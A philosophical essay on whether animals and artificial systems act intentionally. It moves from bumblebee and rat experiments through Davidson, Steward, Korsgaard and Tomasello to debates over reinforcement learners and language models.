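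Bumblebees like rolling balls, so they might have solved the problem by accident. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola acknowledges that the first experiment could not rule this out. The researchers therefore added barriers that hid the flower from the ball's starting point. Smithsonian magazine reports that 16 of 22 bees still succeeded in one such arrangement, where they had to find the flower and then move the ball through a gap in a wall. *Data and code for (2026)* describes a further experiment with two hidden compartments, in which bees had to move the ball into the one where they had earlier seen the flower. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* reports that bees moved the ball to the correct place even when the flower stayed hidden while they did so.

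These results are good evidence that the bees remembered where the flower was and used that memory to direct the ball. Like the detours of *Portia*, they are hard to explain unless the animal represents the place it is trying to reach. It is less certain how much the bees had to work out for themselves. The University of Oulu says that they had never learned to roll the ball, but the researchers' description of their data includes pre-training in which bees moved a ball to get a reward. Bees with that experience could have learned that moving a ball leads to a reward, though not that a ball can serve as a step.

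The bumblebee experiments also left the desire criterion largely untested, because the researchers did not make the sugar unattractive and see whether the bees left the ball alone. But they ran a version with three barriers in which some bees had no flower to reach, which helps to distinguish moving a ball towards a flower from merely playing with it. A more direct test of the belief criterion would be to use a ball that collapsed whenever a bee climbed on it, and see whether the bees stopped moving it into place.

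### Whether the animal represents the act as its own

An animal that passes every test stops pressing when the food goes bad, and also when pressing prevents the food from coming. It therefore represents both the food and how the food depends on pressing. No one has found this much in a bacterium, and it is reasonable to say that such an animal presses in order to get the food. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that even these two criteria may involve some unnecessary theoretical assumptions, but without them it is hard to tell such an animal from one with a well-adapted habit.

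Neither criterion requires the animal to be aware of its reasons. Butterfill compares the rat to someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. The runner may feel only dismay at the thought of missing it, and may never consider whether he is running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver wait. He runs for a purpose, and there are reasons for him to run, but he need not be aware of them as reasons. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons of its own, tied to a particular context, even if it cannot reason in general concepts.

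The tests also do not show whether the rat conceives of the pressing as something *it* is doing. To pass them, a rat needs some state that links the lever going down with food arriving. It must also register when it has pressed, or it could not tell food that follows a press from food that comes anyway. But it could register a press by the feel of the lever under its paw, just as it registers a light or a sound. Unlike the pilot lining up with the runway, a rat could learn that presses bring sugar, and press when it wants sugar, without any thought about itself.

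## Whether animals without concepts of their acts are a different kind of agent

A rat that presses a lever to get sugar seems to be acting, even if it has no thought of itself as pressing. Davidson's views commit him to denying this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a pattern that his argument shares with others:

1. Anything that acts must have certain capacities.
2. Non-human animals lack those capacities.
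3. So non-human animals do not act.

Sceptics about animal agency disagree about which capacities an agent needs. Ralf Stoecker thinks an agent must be able to act on arguments, meaning grounds on which one might reasonably act, while Davidson thinks it must have the concept of belief.

### Davidson on animal belief

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asks what makes a creature rational. His criterion is whether it has propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or intending that something is so. Combined with his theory of action, his argument runs as follows:

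1. Whatever acts does something that is intentional under some description.
2. To do something intentionally is to do it for a reason, and that takes beliefs.
3. Only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of belief.
5. No animal except the human being has a language.
6. So no other animal acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies no place where Davidson draws the last conclusion himself, but his definition of action seems to commit him to it.

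Davidson supports the third line with an example. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson thinks that being surprised means noticing a contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be true, which requires a belief about a belief. He also thinks that nobody could have beliefs without being capable of surprise.

Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the fourth line with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can then observe a wrong response. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it, but Davidson thinks it could never realise its mistake.

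The third line is the weak point, because an animal can notice that things are not as it expected without thinking of its expectation as false. In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Although the monkeys ate lettuce at other times, they now left it alone, searched around the cup and sometimes shrieked at the people watching. Similarly, after sugar water has made a rat ill, the rat may keep working for it until one taste corrects its outdated idea of the drink. Davidson could decline to call such states beliefs, but they help explain what the animal does much as Larry's belief about the barber explains his trip. It is therefore unclear why acting for a reason should require anything more.

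The third line also has an awkward implication about young children. In a test that Hurley describes, an adult watches someone hide a reward in one of two boxes and then leaves the room. Someone swaps the boxes, and the adult comes back and points to the wrong one. Children over five choose the other box, but children under four usually choose the one the adult pointed to. If they fail because they lack the concept of belief, Davidson must say that most three-year-olds have no beliefs. He could reply that a rudimentary grasp of the concept is enough, but then some animals may have one too.

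Davidson's further argument uses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and Malcolm says it thinks the cat is up there. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. We could ask a person how they think of the tree, but there seems to be no way to tell how the dog does. This matters for action because Davidson thinks an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others.

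Experiments can still narrow down what an animal has in mind. The jumping spider *Portia*, for example, responded when the type of prey behind a shutter changed, but apparently not when the prey faced a different way. Tests like this show which differences matter to an animal. They will never distinguish as finely as words do, but an animal can have one thing in mind rather than another, even if less precisely than a speaker could.

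### Steward on the concept of an agent

Steward rejects the first premise of the sceptical pattern. She allows that animals may have no beliefs in Davidson's sense, but denies that an agent needs any. On her account, an agent meets four conditions:

- It can move at least some parts of what we think of as its body.
- It has some form of subjectivity, or point of view.
- It has at least some simple mental states directed at things, such as perceiving, wanting or trying.
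- It settles some of its own bodily movements, so that nothing beforehand made those movements inevitable.

Steward's example is a cockerel that suddenly crosses a farmyard. Perhaps it saw a dog through the gate, wanted some shade, or was trying to get closer to the hens. People give such explanations without supposing that the cockerel believes *that* anything is so. Instinct may ensure that it looks for shade, but Steward thinks we still see the cockerel as deciding exactly where to go.

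Steward also argues from the order in which children acquire concepts. In the study by Gergely and colleagues, twelve-month-olds expected a circle to stop jumping once there was no obstacle to jump over. Gergely and Csibra suggest that infants connect an action, a goal and the obstacles to reaching it, none of which is a state of mind. Given any two, infants can work out the third by assuming that agents take the most efficient route. The psychologist Alan Leslie similarly distinguishes two systems. One starts to develop at around six to eight months and represents agents as acting to bring something about. The other starts in the second year and attributes beliefs and pretence. Steward concludes that the concept of an agent comes first, and she thinks that adults still have the simpler concept.

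This research, like the other work on infants, concerns how children think about agents, so it does not show that there can be agents without beliefs. Similarly, children can recognise water before they hear of hydrogen, even though all water contains hydrogen. The cockerel example supports Steward's view better, because adults who understand what beliefs are still find it natural to explain what the bird does without mentioning beliefs.

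Steward's fourth condition is the most disputable. She uses it to exclude the paramecium, a single-celled organism that Burge counts as acting. She argues that once we learn that a few simple equations govern its movement, the paramecium has nothing left to control. But if causes also made the movements of the cockerel and the farmer inevitable, they would fail the condition too. Steward accepts that her argument leaves open whether any animal, even a human, is an agent in her sense. One could avoid this result by requiring only, as Frankfurt does, that the animal guide its movements, whether or not they were inevitable.

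### Reasons without language

Other philosophers agree with Davidson that agents act for reasons but deny that acting for reasons requires language. Hurley proposes two conditions for a reason to be the animal's own. First, the animal must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, so that it can try one way of getting something and then another. Second, it must be able to make mistakes, which requires a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to a different end.

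A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way, by responding differently in different circumstances to reach the same temperature. But Hurley sees no basis for saying that a thermostat has pursued its target mistakenly rather than pursued another target. She thinks an animal can make real mistakes because it controls its behaviour in more complex ways and because evolution has given its abilities functions, which they can fail to perform. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that people's mistakes raise the same philosophical problem, so having concepts would not solve it.

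Animals that meet both conditions may still be unable to transfer their reasoning from one situation to another. Hurley describes them as occupying "islands of practical rationality". Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen studied. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the fuller dish and so got fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number more often than chance, and so got more sweets. When the real sweets returned, she went back to pointing to the fuller dish.

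Hurley suggests that Sheba had a reason to choose the smaller amount but could act on it only when dealing with symbols. Sheba may instead have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from reaching towards the sweets. Boysen later offered several chimpanzees a choice between real sweets and a numeral. If the sight of sweets were irresistible, they should have pointed to the sweets nearly every time. Three did as well as they had with numerals alone, and only one showed a bias towards the sweets. The result favours Hurley's explanation, though with so few animals it is far from decisive. Sheba is also an odd example of reasoning without concepts, since she needed numerals to do it.

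Hans-Johann Glock has a simpler argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think that animals can respond to reasons without higher-order thought. He takes reasons to be facts, not states of mind. If a dog runs for shelter because it is raining, its reason is the rain, not its belief about the rain. To act for this reason, the dog has to be aware of the rain, but it does not have to be aware of its own awareness. This removes one motive for Davidson's third line. However, a plant may also close its flowers because it is raining, so the argument depends on what it takes to be aware of a fact.

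Caroline Arruda and Daniel Povinelli are more cautious about chimpanzees. They try to show that chimpanzees are agents without assuming that the animals can think about their own thoughts, or even that they have humanlike beliefs. They distinguish actions that someone has considered reasons for from actions that reasons merely direct, such as driving home on autopilot, and argue that chimpanzees perform actions of the second kind. In one experiment, chimpanzees lifted a 7-kilogram box four times and then received an identical-looking box that weighed 1.5 kilograms. They lifted it too high at first, then adjusted over the next few attempts.

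The chimpanzees evidently expected a heavy box and aimed to move it to a certain place. But people also overshoot when they pick up a suitcase that turns out to be empty, because the motor system sets the force in advance. The overshoot is therefore good evidence that the chimpanzees predicted the box's weight, but weaker evidence that they acted for a reason. It is enough for Arruda and Povinelli's modest conclusion, but could not support a claim that chimpanzees know why they are lifting the box.

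A few philosophers instead dispute the second premise of the sceptical pattern, arguing that some animals have the capacities that sceptics demand. Kaufmann, for example, argues that chimpanzees can make the kind of plans that Michael Bratman considers central to human agency. Given all these objections, few philosophers still defend the sceptical argument. Most now accept that animals act, and ask how their agency is related to ours.

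### Additive and transformative views

Two creatures' abilities differ in degree if one has more of what the other has, as when one remembers a hiding place for a day and the other for an hour. They differ in kind if one can do something the other cannot do at all, as people and cats do if people can reflect on their reasons and cats cannot. Such a difference may or may not change the abilities that both creatures have. When a woman and a cat both see a bird on a wall, the woman may see it as the cat does and also be able to think about what she sees, or her ability to think may make her seeing itself different in kind.

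Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls the first view additive. An additive theorist first explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons, then adds a separate ability to monitor and regulate what one perceives and desires. Boyle argues against this view by raising two problems, both modelled on objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

Boyle's Interaction Problem is how reason, if it is a separate ability, could work with perception and desire in the right way. A pilot who sees fog over a runway takes it as a reason to divert. If her seeing had no connection with reasons in itself, it could still cause her decision to divert, but it is harder to explain how it could give her grounds she recognises as grounds. His Unity Problem concerns what entitles a person to say "I". On the additive view, a hungry woman's reason oversees a creature that is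 hungry, as a rider oversees a horse. Boyle asks why she should then think "I am hungry" and not "it is hungry".

An additive theorist can reply that one animal may have several abilities. A bat that finds its way by both sight and echoes is still one bat, so the woman who feels hunger and the woman who thinks about it can be one animal. This reply is not quite enough, because Mrs GP's anarchic hand belonged to the same human being who made her decisions, yet she spoke of it as having a mind of its own. The additive theorist could add that Mrs GP's decisions did not affect what her hand did, whereas an ordinary woman's decision usually settles whether she eats. Boyle's problems show that an additive theory has to explain how reason and desire work together, but they do not rule out such an explanation.

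Boyle prefers a "transformative" view, on which reason changes the abilities that people seem to share with other animals. This view fits well with McDowell's claim that a woman catching a frisbee puts into practice an idea of something to do, while a dog catching one does not. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward applies the view to skill in general and criticises researchers who treat human reasoning as a separate layer on top of skilled bodily engagement with the world.

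The transformative view risks making animals too unlike us. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk that shares its title with a critique of such views, argues that if other animals do not perceive in exactly our sense, they do not perceive at all. That seems too strong. Swallows and bees both fly, though their wings differ in structure and evolved separately. There could likewise be two kinds of perceiving. There may be no separate ingredient that turns what the two have in common, the additive theorist's starting point, into human perceiving, just as none turns colour into red in Lavin's example.

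Boyle himself has since accepted a limited form of addition. According to Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle's later work treats a basic form of self-awareness as part of every human state of mind, but reflection as a further achievement. This view is more plausible, since people plainly act without reflection much of the time.

### Korsgaard's instincts and Anscombe's cat

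Korsgaard also places the difference in self-consciousness. She thinks an animal perceives things as calling for certain responses. An antelope sees a lion as something to run from, and its instincts connect what it sees with what it does. In her view, instinct leaves room for learning that new things are dangerous, so it is not mechanical. Human beings who meet a lion are frightened too, but they can also be aware that their fear is moving them to run. They can then ask whether they have a good reason to run, and they need principles of their own to answer.

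On this view, the antelope really acts and represents what it is running from, but it does not represent its reason as a reason. Korsgaard's account has elements of both views. She starts from something people share with animals, such as fear, but thinks self-consciousness changes its role, so that fear no longer settles what a human being will do. Her account fits someone who stands her ground to protect a child better than it fits someone who bolts from a charging dog. Korsgaard might say that the person who bolts could have questioned his fear, but he may not have had time.

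Anscombe was willing to ascribe an intention to a cat stalking a bird, but she thought that the cat cannot *express* an intention, because it has no way to do so apart from the stalking itself. She ascribed the intention partly because people say that the cat is crouching and slinking along, and that in doing so it is stalking the bird. The wider description explains the narrower one, as "replenishing the water supply" explains "operating the pump". The cat also sees the bird, and what it does if it catches the bird confirms what it was after.

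The man at the pump can say what he is doing. If he says he is filling the cistern while the water runs into a ditch, the mistake is in his performance, as it is when the shopper buys margarine instead of butter. The cat also fails when it pounces on a bird and misses, but its failure doesn't require it to have had a false account of its own act. It need only have represented the bird and where the bird would be.

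O'Brien compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it sees a large dog, so it gives up and lies down in the sun to wait until the dog has moved away. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks that it would be wrong to take it, and decides to leave it. The cat stops because it is afraid, without judging that it would be a mistake to go on. O'Brien suggests that both could belong to a general category of intentional agents, with those that can recognise reasons and make decisions forming a narrower kind within it. If so, the child and the cat could be different kinds of agent and both still act intentionally.

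### How one kind of agent could come from another

Any such difference must have arisen somehow, both in evolution and in each child. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, offers a series of four types of agent among the ancestors of human beings:

| Type of agency | Where Tomasello places it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates |
| Intentional | Early mammals |
| Rational | Early apes |
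| Shared | Early humans |

All four types of agent use feedback to pursue goals, choose how to act in their situation, and check how well they are doing. In Tomasello's fuller account, intentional agents can also try out possible actions in their imagination, and rational agents can monitor their own decision-making. On this view, reason existed before human beings, and human agency is most distinctive because people later learned to form goals together and hold one another to shared standards.

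Tomasello's series is an additive theory of the kind Boyle criticises, since each type of agent keeps the earlier abilities and gains new ones. One advantage of the series is that its steps are small enough to study, but its order describes only one line of descent. *Portia*, whose ancestors separated from ours long before there were mammals, can choose a detour before setting out, so at least some planning seems to have evolved without the same history. The divisions also depend on what one considers important. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, divide animals by whether they have meaningful experience of the world, and treat those that are "meta-Intentional" as a special case.

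A common objection to drawing a sharp line around human agency is that it makes the origin of that agency mysterious. If infants did not act at all, it would be hard to explain how they learn to act for reasons, and the same goes for our ancestors. This objection is strong against Davidson but weaker against Boyle or Korsgaard, who allow that other animals act. A difference in kind can also arise gradually. As Steward remarks in another context, red differs from pink even if there is no fact about how to classify some shades in between.

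Even so, the transformative view has more to explain. An additive theorist can study how children learn to reflect while treating their hunger and eyesight as working much as before. A transformative theorist holds that reason changes hunger and eyesight too, and so ought to say how a six-year-old's hunger differs in kind from the hunger she felt as a baby. One possible answer is that a six-year-old can be hungry for her lunch at noon or ashamed of wanting a second helping. But an additive theorist would say that both are ordinary hunger combined with new thoughts.

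### The bird and the pilot

Homing pigeons provide a way to compare these accounts. Researchers have kept pigeons for several days in rooms where the lights go on and off six hours early or late. When they release the birds on a sunny day, most set off roughly a quarter-turn away from the direction of home, because they use the sun as a compass and their internal clocks are now wrong. Under thick cloud, experienced birds usually set off in the right direction, so they must have another way to find it.

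Davidson would have to say that these pigeons do not believe that home lies that way, and so are not acting when they fly in that direction. But the flight does not merely happen to them, as it would if a gale carried them off course. Steward's first three conditions fit them much better, since they move their own bodies, presumably perceive the sun, and are trying to get home. Hurley can explain why they have gone wrong and are not simply heading somewhere else. Their sense of direction has the function of getting them home, and they have more than one means to that end. An autopilot with a faulty sensor also flies the wrong way, but its heading counts as wrong only because a pilot selected a different one.

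A pilot with a faulty compass may turn away from Athens just as confidently. She and the pigeon are both wrong about where their destination is, but she also thinks of her turn as a turn towards Athens, so she is wrong about what she is doing. If a controller tells her, she can take back what she said, correct the turn, and ask why she trusted the compass. A pigeon that sees a familiar landmark can correct its course, but there is no evidence that it ever had a conception of its turn to take back. The difference is one of kind because a better memory or sharper eyes would bring the pigeon no closer to having such a conception.

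The difference may not extend to everything the pilot does. When turbulence tips a wing, she levels it before she has time to think, and a swallow hit by a gust also levels out. If her quick corrections were the same whether she was thinking about the flight or about dinner, an additive theory would describe them well. A defender of the transformative view could reply that she would let the wing drop if she meant to turn, so even a quick correction depends on what she takes herself to be doing. But a swallow also lets its wing drop when it needs to dodge a hawk. Her planned turn towards the runway supports the transformative view better, because her idea of lining up the plane determines which movements belong to the turn and when it is complete.

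## Arguments over whether an artificial system can act intentionally

A homing pigeon can turn for home but cannot tell anyone what it is doing. A large language model, a computer program that learns to continue text, can write that it is planning a route to Athens, give reasons for the route, and withdraw them when a user corrects it. With additional software, it can also run code and browse the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model combined with such software an agent, and defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt. Some programs plainly meet that definition, but philosophers disagree about whether any program acts intentionally.

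### Purposes that come from a designer

A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people made the thermometer and know how to read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A person's thought that the room is cold has original intentionality, because it is about the room without anyone else giving it that meaning. One can extend the distinction from meanings to purposes and argue as follows:

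1. A machine has purposes only because its designers or users gave them to it.
2. A purpose that a thing has only because someone gave it is not the thing's own.
3. To act intentionally, a thing must act on a purpose of its own.
4. So no machine acts intentionally.

Lynne Rudder Baker's "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981) offers a reason to think that a machine could never form a purpose for itself. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs her argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

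1. An original agent, whose agency does not come from anyone else's, must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention is to think "I shall do this" and endorse the thought, which takes a first-person perspective.
3. A machine can only transform the information it receives according to rules.
4. No amount of information about a thing, described from outside, adds up to a first-person thought.
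5. So no machine can be an original agent.

Oedipus illustrates the fourth premise, since he can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker also thinks that a being with a first-person perspective must be conscious of its thoughts as its own. This requires more than representing the act, because a creature could represent its movement as the way to get something without being conscious of having that thought.

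Berkich rejects the second premise because people do not meet its requirement either. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger scrambles up a tree intentionally, but if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would probably catch him. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which the caveman acts intentionally if he wants to be safe, believes that climbing will make him safe, and climbs because of that desire and belief. The belief must be about the caveman, but he does not have to think of himself as "I". A robot could meet a similar condition by representing itself, whether or not it was conscious.

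Oedipus's beliefs about the killer of Laius are in fact about himself, but he does not act on them as beliefs about himself, so representing oneself is not always enough. A robot's marker for its own position on a map is more useful to it than the description "the killer of Laius" is to Oedipus, because the robot turns its wheels when the marker is heading for a rock. A representation connected to the robot's movements in this way plays much of the role that "I" plays for a person, and it could be part of representing the act.

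Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car with a set of notched plastic disks. Each disk made the car follow a different route, fixed in advance by whoever cut the notches. But a machine with sensors can collect information that no programmer supplied, and a machine that learns can change its own rules, as if the toy car could cut new notches whenever it met an obstacle. The Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* received a destination from mission control, then built maps of the ground, compared possible routes, and picked one.

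Baker later weakened her requirement. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and dogs share. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried it, reasoning from its own point of view without a concept of itself. She also came to think that artefacts are not inferior to natural objects just because somebody made them for a purpose. Berkich warns that these changes may not help the case for machine agency much if she kept her old view of programming. He also calls what the rovers do the crudest sort of intention-formation, and grants that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs.

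The rovers are a good reply to Baker but a weaker one to the argument about designers, because mission control chose where they were going. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the goals of AI systems generally come from people in this way. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. The program might learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and decide to suggest a helpline. But it would do so to get vulnerable people to seek help, which is the designers' goal, and any goals the program set for itself would be steps towards that one.

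However, a purpose can come from someone else and still be one's own. A pilot may fly to Athens only because her airline assigned her the flight, yet she flies there intentionally. The second premise is therefore false as it stands. Popa could reply that the pilot accepted the assignment and could have refused it, whereas the program cannot refuse. This difference is real, but it concerns what the pilot can do with a purpose once she has it, not where it came from. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly accept that people set most of the goals of current AI systems, but deny that agency as such requires goals to come from outside.

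### Whether training by reward changes the case

Engineers build many modern systems as programs that learn, rather than writing out their behaviour step by step. They train these programs by different methods, and Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the method can determine whether a program becomes an agent.

AlexNet, a program that sorts images into a thousand categories, learned by supervised learning. It assigned probabilities to the possible labels for an image, received the correct label, and adjusted itself to do better on similar images. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, used reinforcement learning. It received the picture on the screen and the change in the score, but not the correct move. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which image came next.

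For each situation *s* and action *a*, DQN estimates the total reward it can expect to receive from then on. This estimate is written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each action it calculates an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts its old estimate to reduce the error.

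Suppose a player can either pick up a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or fetch a key worth nothing and open a door worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero and *γ* is 0.9. The first time the program opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If it makes the whole correction at once, its estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it fetches the key, it receives no points, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for fetching the key becomes 9, so it will now prefer the key to the coin, even though nobody told it that the key was useful.

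Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning has goals because it learns to do things that help it obtain rewards later. On his view, AlexNet, an image classifier, has a function, as a heart does, but no goals. Both kinds of system meet Dretske's requirement that learning should establish what a system's internal states lead it to do, so Butlin concludes that Dretske's theory is too weak.

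Training by reward weakens the argument from derived purposes without refuting it. The designers decided that points would count as reward, but the program came to fetch the key because of what followed when it did. A possible objection is that a rat in an experiment already wants sugar, while nothing in DQN favours points until engineers make its learning depend on them. But natural selection gave the rat its taste for sugar, and breeders gave sheepdogs much of their tendency to herd. Animals therefore have derived purposes too, if a purpose is derived whenever something outside the creature explains it. Counting only purposes that come from a designer would exclude the rat's but not the sheepdog's, so the sheepdog would still be a counterexample.

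DQN can bring things about without conceiving of them in any of the three senses. It stores a value for fetching the key but has no separate representation of the open door. If the door became worthless, DQN would go on fetching the key until new experience lowered that value. The well-practised rats likewise kept pressing a lever after their food had gone bad.

Other programs contain a model of their environment and use it to predict the outcome of each possible action. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that these programs can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they represent outcomes and represent their possible actions as ways of reaching them. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) requires less, holding that systems like DQN, which do not look ahead, can also have intent. The two views may agree about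 everything that happens inside DQN and differ only over whether it is enough to be called "intent".

### Choosing and sampling

A person who chooses can usually stand by her choice afterwards or admit that it was a mistake. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot do this:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
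2. To commit itself, an agent must have states that are meaningful for it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent like this has the free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such states and cannot regard what they produce as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet supports the fourth premise partly by describing how a model generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A procedure then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet points out that a random pick does not make anyone the author of the result, even if it may look like choosing.

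Random selection is not itself choice, but Keshet would deny that the model chooses even if the procedure always took the most probable token. Randomness does not rule out choice either, since a woman who cannot decide between two dishes may toss a coin and then intentionally order the one it selects. The important question is whether anything in the process that sets the probabilities amounts to weighing the options.

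Keshet thinks not, because models learn to predict text, and text by itself does not connect words with things. He extends this argument to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several solutions and select the most common, but in his view it does not recognise any of them as a reason. Language models can also learn in other ways, however. Van Duijn and colleagues describe systems that use reinforcement learning to adapt to feedback on their actions. Since each token a model produces becomes part of its next input, a reward at the end can change how it behaves at the start, much as the points for the door made DQN fetch the key. So if Butlin is right, some language models have goals, though Keshet could still deny that those goals are the models' own.

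Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would object to the fourth premise more generally. They would say that a model had commitments if its states did everything that a person's commitments do, including making it keep to a plan and correct its lapses. Keshet replies that this still would not show that the states meant anything *to* the model. He may be right, but then it is unclear what would show it, and the same doubt could arise about other people.

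Keshet's premises require the agent to represent its act as its own. They also require it to represent the reason for the act, since commitment involves responding to reasons as reasons. These requirements may be appropriate for moral responsibility, but they are too strict for intentional action in general. Anscombe's cat stalks a bird intentionally without committing itself to anything. One could therefore accept Keshet's whole argument and still think that some machines act intentionally, as cats do.

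### Whether a language model can mean what it writes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, rely on a less demanding kind of intention. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". In fact it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. They generalise from cases like this one:

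1. What words mean on a particular occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends.
2. Language models do not have the necessary intentions.
3. So the text they produce is meaningless.

The intention can be implicit. Sita does not have to think about the conventions of English or tell herself what she is trying to communicate. It is enough that she said "bat" because of a thought about the animal, and that she has some grasp of what the word means, even if she cannot put it into words. She therefore represents what she wants to convey and, at least implicitly, represents her words as the means of conveying it.

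Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that models process tokens without any information about what they stand for. For example, "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which subway line goes there, whereas a model, they say, only calculates which tokens are likely to come next. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because although a word enters the model in the same form each time, later stages of processing change that form according to the words around it. Calculating what comes next also does not rule out representing the subway, since such a representation might make the calculation accurate.

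Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen object to the first premise. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel in fact proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. The name refers to him because other people have used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can pick up names from a community in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a very slight intention might be necessary, but see no clear argument that models lack it.

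Another objection compares a model with a photocopier, which intends nothing but can produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy is meaningful only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model produces new text. They add that a model would learn the same thing from a language with the same word patterns but different meanings. But it is hard to change the meanings while keeping the patterns, since people write that bats can fly partly because bats do fly.

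This dispute, unlike the one about DQN, is largely about machines. Both sides could accept that a speaker needs some slight intention and still disagree about whether anything in a language model counts as one. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model cannot assert, promise or lie, which Baker also concluded about computers. That would leave open whether a chess program can mean to capture a queen, because capturing a queen does not involve saying anything.

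### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that people should worry less about what is inside a system and more about how best to predict it. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do. In Dennett's view, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system.

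This seems to make agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) avoids that result by treating the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but they do not think gravity consists in the explanation. Similarly, if beliefs and goals best explain what a system does, that is a good reason to think it really has them.

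List considers a system to have free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives, and controls what it does. Control requires its beliefs and goals to make a difference to its actions. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian controls its braking if it would not have braked without registering the pedestrian, and would still have braked in similar circumstances if it had registered one. List thinks the car's circuits can follow fixed rules without ruling out free will, because the alternatives need to exist only at the level at which we describe the car's choices. Similarly, we can explain a person's vote by her intentions without denying that neurons move her arm.

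People readily see intentions almost anywhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and a circle move about and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot, but List requires successful explanations. Keshet's more serious objection is that treating a system as if it had beliefs can help us predict its behavior without showing that those beliefs mean anything to the system. List could answer that the same is true of people, and that much of our evidence about people also comes from the success of such explanations.

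List excludes a thermostat and a simple chess computer because one can explain both just as well without mentioning choices. The chess computer, for example, follows a fixed rule for getting from each position to the next. He contrasts these with systems so complex that no such explanation is practicable. But whether an explanation is practicable depends partly on who is explaining. If engineers found a simple rule behind a complicated program, List would have to conclude that they had been wrong to call it an agent, although the program would not have changed. Complexity is also not enough, since a thunderstorm is hard to predict but supposing that it wants something does not improve the prediction.

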